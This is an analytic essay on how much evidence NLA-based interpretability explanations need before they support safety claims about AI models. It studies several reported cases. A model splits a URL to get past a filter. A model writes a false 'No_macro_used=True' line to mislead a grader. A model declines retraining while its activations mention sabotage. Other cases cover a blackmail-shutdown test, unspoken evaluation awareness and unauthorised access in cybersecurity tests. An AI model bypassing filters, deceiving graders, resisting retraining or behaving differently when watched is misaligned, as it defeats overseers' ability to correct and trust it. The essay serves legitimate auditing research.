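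There is some evidence that activations do record what caused a behaviour, at least when the cause is a hint in the prompt. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026), a linear probe on the activations could detect whether a hint had caused the model's answer, but readers of the NLA's explanations recovered little of this information. Activation oracles didn't match the probe either. Better verbalizers might report what these missed, and Bazzani and Mossing did improve results on their auditing tests with NLAs that draw on several layers and positions.

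The experiments also involved different tasks. An auditing game rewards finding a hypothesis, while CHIVE supplies the hypothesis and rewards testing it. Reiter and colleagues made the same distinction after the stop-smoking trial, and thought a large trial was worth the cost only for testing hypotheses. An unreliable tool can still be good for finding them, since one useful lead may make up for many false ones if leads are easy to check.

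Karvonen and colleagues reply that when an auditor wants to explain one specific behaviour, thinking of the cause is rarely the hard part. They expect a leading language model to name roughly the right cause within 10 to 100 guesses, but the auditor must still work out which guess is right. They accept that descriptions could be more valuable for scanning many transcripts, when nobody yet knows which behaviour to ask about.

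When auditors use an NLA to check whether a model suspects it is being tested, they already have a hypothesis. The transcript may never mention the suspicion, and these tools seem best at detecting such unmentioned concepts. But whether the model behaved well because of that suspicion is a causal question, and the NLA in the CHIVE experiments almost never answered causal questions.

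## Standards for explanations used in safety claims

Different uses of an explanation need very different amounts of evidence. Suppose an NLA's description of an activation mentions that someone is testing the model. An auditor might use it to decide which transcript to read next. The auditor might also conclude that the model recognised the test, that it behaved well for that reason, or that a newer test arouses less suspicion than an older one. If no description mentioned a test, the auditor might conclude that the model did not suspect one.

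Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that others could cleanly verify or falsify. Cotra adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control.

### Standards that researchers have proposed

Most existing proposals concern scores and methods. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* proposes that a score should beat the best explanation-free baseline, and experiments by Li and colleagues show why a verbalizer needs a text-only baseline. Yang and colleagues offer a short checklist for choosing metrics, checking that they measure the intended quality, and using LLM judges. The Human Evaluation Datasheet covers how to report human ratings.

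Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating NLA descriptions as a source of hypotheses to test by other methods. Šekrst and Geld want an experiment before anyone claims to know what an internal state does.

An auditor also needs to know how much evidence each conclusion requires. The table gives a minimum for five kinds of claim. These minimums are inferred from the failures described in earlier sections, not taken from a published standard, though some overlap with the recommendations above.

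| Claim | Example | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Something is worth checking | "Look for Russian in the training data" | A way to check it at reasonable cost |
| The model represents a concept | "The model represents the user as Russian" | The description contains more than a text-only reader would guess, and a method without a verbalizer agrees |
| The representation causes a behaviour | "It answered in Russian for that reason" | Changing the representation changes the behaviour as predicted, and an unrelated change of equal size doesn't |
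| One condition shows more of something than another | "This test arouses more suspicion than that one" | The same procedure and similar error rates in both conditions, and a difference too large for chance |
| Something dangerous is absent | "The model has no hidden objective" | A measured detection rate on known cases, and a large enough search of the right cases |

### Leads

A lead only has to be worth the time it takes to check, so most leads can be false if checking is quick. Suppose 10 of 1,000 transcripts contain a real problem, and an NLA flags half of those 10 and 4% of the rest. It flags about 45 transcripts, and nearly nine in ten of those flags are wrong. But an auditor who read the flagged transcripts would find 5 with a problem, compared with fewer than one on average in 45 transcripts chosen at random.

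Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview in which the model had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" in its script. The NLA descriptions presented this line as a way to mislead a grader. Anyone can confirm from the script that the line is false, whatever the model was thinking when it wrote it.

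An unchecked lead becomes a problem when a report presents it as a finding. Reporting only the leads that worked is also misleading, because readers can't tell how often the tool is wrong.

### Claims that a model represents something

To claim that a model represents a concept, an auditor has to rule out that the verbalizer inferred the concept from the text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 contains a case where this is hard. Mythos 5 had instructions not to access the internet directly, and a filter rejected its first attempt. It wrote in its visible reasoning that it would check whether the network was reachable, then got round the filter by splitting the web address into fragments such as "ht" and "tps://". The NLA described this as a "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter".

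Anthropic concludes that the model internally represented its action as getting around the restriction. That is probably true, but a programmer who saw the rejected request followed by the split address would say the same. The description therefore tells readers little that they couldn't learn from the transcript.

In a more informative case from the card, the model had to search a knowledge base exhaustively but stopped after one tool call. The NLA's output included "token budget exhaustion", although a counter in the transcript showed that 2.43 million tokens remained. A text-only reader who noticed the counter would be less likely to suggest that the budget had run out. But running out of budget is a common reason for an agent to stop early, so the verbalizer could have guessed it. Giving the transcript to a text-only model several times would show how often it makes the same guess.

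The second requirement is agreement from a method that doesn't use a verbalizer. Anthropic used such a method to study *grader awareness*, signs that a model in training is thinking about how its work will be graded. The researchers recorded the activation at the end of a short prompt, "The Assistant is writing code:", and at the end of longer versions that mentioned training and grading. The difference gave them a direction associated with grading. They measured how closely activations from real training transcripts aligned with this direction. In the coding environments where models were most likely to exploit a grader, the alignment was stronger for transcripts that the NLA had marked as grader-aware.

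This agreement is useful because the direction came from a few fixed prompts and did not depend on the NLA. The researchers also tried to measure grader awareness with SAEs and couldn't. They suspect that the SAEs lacked the right features or that their method of interpreting features was inadequate. They were right to report this failure, because trying several methods and publishing only those that agree makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

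### Claims about causes

Even an accurate description of what a model represents doesn't show why the model acted as it did. In the token-budget case, Anthropic suggests that a mistaken association with a nearly exhausted budget was part of why the model stopped early. The descriptions alone can't support this, because in the CHIVE experiments NLA descriptions often mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, whether or not one had caused the other. A direct test would be to weaken the representation of a low budget and see whether the model kept searching.

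Anthropic was more cautious about another transcript in the same card, in which someone had written the beginning of a harmful answer on Mythos 5's behalf. The model continued it briefly, then refused to go on. The NLA descriptions repeatedly mentioned a test, but Anthropic writes that it can't determine from this example whether the suspicion of being tested contributed to the refusal. The same caution should apply to the token budget.

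Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed up on a causal claim in the pre-deployment audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, using a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. Opus 4.6 answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer. The researchers then used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to a particular output. In the graph, both numbers contributed to the model's answer, but 491 contributed more.

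The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model noticed the discrepancy and hadn't planned to deceive the user. The graph supports their account of where 491 came from, but their reading of the deception is less well supported because it assumes that the NLA's descriptions of earlier tokens would have mentioned a plan if there had been one.

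The study of grader awareness has stronger causal evidence. Anthropic steered the model away from its representations of grading and measured three habits:

- flagging minor decisions as judgment calls
- drawing attention to its own good conduct
- declaring that it had followed the user's instructions

All three became less common, and the model earned less reward for its behaviour. Pushing a model's activations in any direction can change what it writes, so as a control, the researchers steered with the difference between "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station".

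Grader awareness doesn't fully explain these habits. When the researchers made the training prompts look more like real use, the habits also became less common, but NLA-measured grader awareness fell only modestly. Anthropic concludes that other features of the prompts also affect the habits. The experiments used a somewhat different version of Mythos 5 from the one Anthropic released.

### Unspoken evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

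Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim that NLAs can detect when Opus 4.6 recognises a safety test but doesn't say so. In one test, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair. It could blackmail him but doesn't. In one transcript, its written reasoning never mentions a test, but an NLA description includes "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

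One striking description proves little, so the researchers measured how often such descriptions occur.

1. They choose 50 random tokens from the model's responses in a transcript, leaving out tool calls.
2. The NLA describes the activation at each token.
3. A language model grades each description for whether it refers to a test.
4. The transcript counts as evaluation-aware if any of the 50 descriptions does.

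The grader has to distinguish references to a test from descriptions of a task that only looks like one. "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" counts as aware because GPQA is a benchmark for AI models, but "Indian chemistry exam format" does not. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, and their labels matched the grader's on 97%.

To validate the measurement, the researchers used three manipulations that ought to change how strongly the model believes it is in a test.

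NLA-measured awareness was compared between 16 tests, seven of alignment and nine of capability, and transcripts from real use. The rate was above 5% on 10 of the tests, and on seven of those 10 the model never expressed awareness. The measure flagged two of 50 internal transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

The steering experiment used the difference between the model's activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and its activations on a matched control prompt. Adding this difference to the activations raised NLA-measured awareness on all six tests tried, and subtracting it lowered awareness on all six.

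Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to resemble real requests. For example, a GPQA question about an unknown compound became a message from someone who had just made it in the lab. Awareness was equal or lower on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

Comparing tests with real use and editing prompts for realism both leave open the possibility that the verbalizer, rather than the model it describes, recognises the test. Tests differ from real use in their text, and the verbalizer began as a copy of Opus 4.6, so it could recover a question's format from the activation and identify the benchmark. Some descriptions do name SWE-bench, a programming benchmark. Realism edits also change the text, so a reader of the edited prompts would find them less like tests too.

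Steering changes the activations directly, but the researchers added the vector at every layer, including the one the NLA reads. The NLA may therefore have described the added vector. That would show it can detect the concept, but not that the unaltered model represented it. The drop in mentions of a test after subtracting the vector is more informative, because it suggests that the original mentions depended on something in the activations.

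Together, these results are good evidence that the measurement responds to a representation of testing, but weaker evidence that the model believes it is being tested. Both flagged Claude Code transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, so the NLA's explanations may have correctly described a representation of evaluations even if the model didn't believe it was in one. A stricter experiment would train two versions of a model and teach only one that a certain kind of question comes from a benchmark. If the NLA's explanations mentioned a test more often for that version on identical text, text inversion couldn't explain the difference.

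### How often the measurement is wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the 2 flagged transcripts out of 50, or 4%, as an approximate noise floor. This estimate is very rough because it rests on so few transcripts, and its exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%. Anthropic also reports a rate below 1% for real conversations on Claude.ai, so the true rate may be near the low end of that interval, though coding sessions could differ from ordinary chats.

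A test with a measured rate of 6% may therefore be no different from real use. If researchers compared 50 transcripts from a test with the 50 from Claude Code, a standard significance test would distinguish the two groups only if at least 10 of the test transcripts were flagged, a rate of 20%.

The rule that any one of 50 descriptions is enough makes the result very sensitive to small errors. If the chance of a false flag is e for each description, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a transcript is

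1 − (1 − e)⁵⁰

| False flags per description | Transcripts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% |
| 0.3% | 14% |
| 1% | 39% |
| 3% | 78% |

An error in one description per thousand is enough to produce the 4% the researchers found. Errors probably cluster, since a conversation about evaluations can trigger many flags at once. The rate per transcript would then be lower than the table shows.

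The table also helps interpret the 97% agreement. If the remaining 3% were all false flags and occurred at that rate in real use, the measure would have flagged most of the Claude Code transcripts. It flagged only two, so the grader's rate of false flags must be lower on ordinary text. The 186 descriptions are too few to show how much lower, because a sample of that size would usually contain no errors at an error rate of one in a thousand. The comparison with real use is therefore a better check on false flags, but it needs far more than 50 transcripts.

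The measurement also misses some awareness. On the blackmail test, it detected less than the model expressed in its own words. One reason is that a sample of 50 tokens from a response of several thousand can easily skip the sentence that mentions a test. But even at tokens next to such a sentence, the NLA descriptions didn't indicate awareness.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They write that the any-of-50 rule is arbitrary and that they have no evidence that the measure is calibrated, so a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes 20% of the time that it is in a test. They recommend using the measure only to compare tests or conditions. The evidence can support such comparisons if the error rates are similar in the conditions compared. If one condition included more real conversations about AI evaluation, for example, its rate would rise for reasons unrelated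 to suspicion.

### Changes in a later system card

For Mythos 5, Anthropic replaced the any-of-50 rule with the percentage of tokens whose descriptions showed evaluation awareness, based on 300 tokens sampled from each transcript. This is a clear improvement because, with one false flag per thousand descriptions, an any-of-300 rule would wrongly flag 26% of transcripts, while the percentage would rise by only 0.1 points on average, regardless of sample size.

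They also compared the NLA with two other measures. One used probes, which measure how closely activations align with directions associated with being tested. For the other, they asked Mythos 5 at the end of a transcript how likely it was that the transcript came from a test. Each measure separated tests from real use and gave higher values for scenarios that another Claude model rated as more suspicious.

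The three measures correlated only weakly with one another. Anthropic suggests that they may capture different aspects of evaluation awareness, or that some may be noisy or flawed. The follow-up question could overestimate awareness, since it prompts the model to look for signs of a test that it hadn't detected before.

The disagreement matters most for the tests Anthropic built from real Claude Code sessions. According to the probes, Mythos 5 was about as aware in these tests as in real sessions, but the NLA and the follow-up question showed markedly more awareness in the tests. An auditor who used only the probes could conclude that the tests were realistic enough, while one who used only the NLA would conclude that they were not. Neither conclusion is safe until someone explains the disagreement.

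Anthropic also tested whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. On 200 test scenarios, the researchers weakened each of three directions related to testing, and five arbitrary directions as controls. Weakening one of the three, associated with behaving differently when observed, made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. Weakening the other two had smaller or less consistent effects. Weakening the control directions changed the amount of misbehaviour by comparable or smaller amounts, so the increase in misbehaviour is weaker evidence on its own than together with the drop in mentions of tests.

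Anthropic warns in the card that it doesn't treat NLA descriptions as "reliable readouts" of the model's thoughts. It writes that, on their own, they show only that the model associates its situation with the concepts they mention. That is a sensible limit for a single description. The work on grader awareness stays within it, but the suggested explanation for the model's early stop goes beyond it.

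### Claims that something is absent

An auditor may also want to claim that a model has no dangerous tendency. Average performance is weak evidence for this. Reiter, for example, considers a medical language model unacceptable if it produces good output 99.9% of the time and harmful output 0.1% of the time. He argues that a performance evaluation can use a representative sample, but a safety evaluation has to look for misbehaviour everywhere, including in unusual cases that are hard to predict.

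In his example, one output in 1,000 is harmful, so a sample of 300 cases would probably miss the problem. Even a perfect test would have a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of finding no harmful output.

More generally, suppose dangerous cases make up a share q of the total and a tool detects each with probability d. The chance of no detections in n random cases is (1 − dq)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an approximate upper limit on q:

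q ≤ 3 / (n · d)

If a tool detects no dangerous cases among 300, the upper limit on the rate of dangerous cases is 1%, assuming the tool never misses one. If it misses half of them, the limit is 2%, and if it misses nine in ten, the limit is 10%. To bring the limit down to Reiter's 0.1%, an auditor would need about 3,000 cases with a perfect tool, or 6,000 with one that misses half. An auditor can't calculate the limit if nobody has measured the tool's detection rate.

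Auditing games give some idea of how low the detection rate can be. Agents with an NLA, and no access to the training data, found the hidden objective of an altered Claude Haiku 3.5 in at most 15% of runs. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a similar objective. One unsuccessful run should lower this only to about 8.6%:

(0.1 × 0.85) / (0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9) ≈ 0.086

More runs would help, but less than the formula suggests if they all fail for the same reason. For example, an NLA trained at the wrong layer may never mention the relevant concept. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also speculate that a model may be unable to put some of its information into words. A model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour might not be able to describe the trigger, even though other interpretability methods can detect it.

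Compute also limits the search. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Auditors have to choose which sections of a long transcript to examine, and they may miss the relevant ones.

A search can also fail because it doesn't cover the right transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The scan, which didn't use NLAs, led Anthropic to three incidents but missed a fourth, which was in an overlooked set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access.

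Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter selected 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding the known incidents was a useful check, but with only four, a search that detects just 47% of such incidents would still find them all about 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like, which may have made them easier to find than unfamiliar kinds of incidents.

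### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) depends on a claim of absence, that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" in its models. This roughly means that the models are very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies that appear across many situations and that nobody has noticed. Anthropic supports this with four other claims, based on its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, the training of the models in question, and its alignment assessment.

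Combining several kinds of evidence is reasonable, since no single test could establish the claim. But if the supporting claims share a weakness, the combined evidence is weaker than it looks. One limitation Anthropic lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. If so, good behaviour in tests of both earlier and current models would be less reassuring. NLA measurements could help estimate the size of this problem, but they are uncalibrated and disagree with the other measures.

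METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe it as a relatively lightweight review based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

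The review gives little independent support to interpretability evidence. Its favourable conclusion depends mainly on what the models can't do, and the reviewers could not rerun an NLA or check its descriptions against other transcripts. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication or redact the review, though Jurkovic and colleagues report that it made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions.

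### Whether strict standards would discard early warnings

One objection is that strict standards would make auditors ignore useful warnings. The early mentions of Russian in Opus 4.6's activations led researchers to faulty training data. If they had waited for a causal experiment before taking the descriptions seriously, they might have found the fault later or not at all. Interpretability methods are also new, and an auditor who won't use them until they are well validated may have no better way to detect what a model doesn't express.

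The objection is right about explanations used as leads, but it doesn't justify lower standards for the other claims. A plausible reason was enough to justify searching the training data for Russian. Publishing the claim that this data caused the model to answer in Russian would require stronger evidence, and claiming that no similar faults remained would require even stronger evidence.

The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences. A false warning leads to an unnecessary investigation and perhaps a delayed release, while a false claim that a problem is absent could lead a company to release a dangerous model. It therefore makes sense to investigate on weak evidence but require strong evidence for reassurance. This works only if auditors can keep up with the false alarms, since auditors with thousands of unchecked flags will start to ignore them.

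A company might also call a description only a lead whenever its content is unwelcome. In one of the Mythos 5 transcripts, an investigator asked the model to consent to retraining. It declined and disavowed sabotage, while the NLA descriptions mentioned "weighing sabotage". Anthropic cautions against reading this as the model's real attitude, because a conversation about autonomy could prompt the NLA to mention such things. This objection is fair, but it also applies to the descriptions of fatigue in the same card, which come from a very long coding session. Anthropic could test it in both cases by giving a text-only model the transcript and checking whether it mentions sabotage or fatigue as often as the NLA does.
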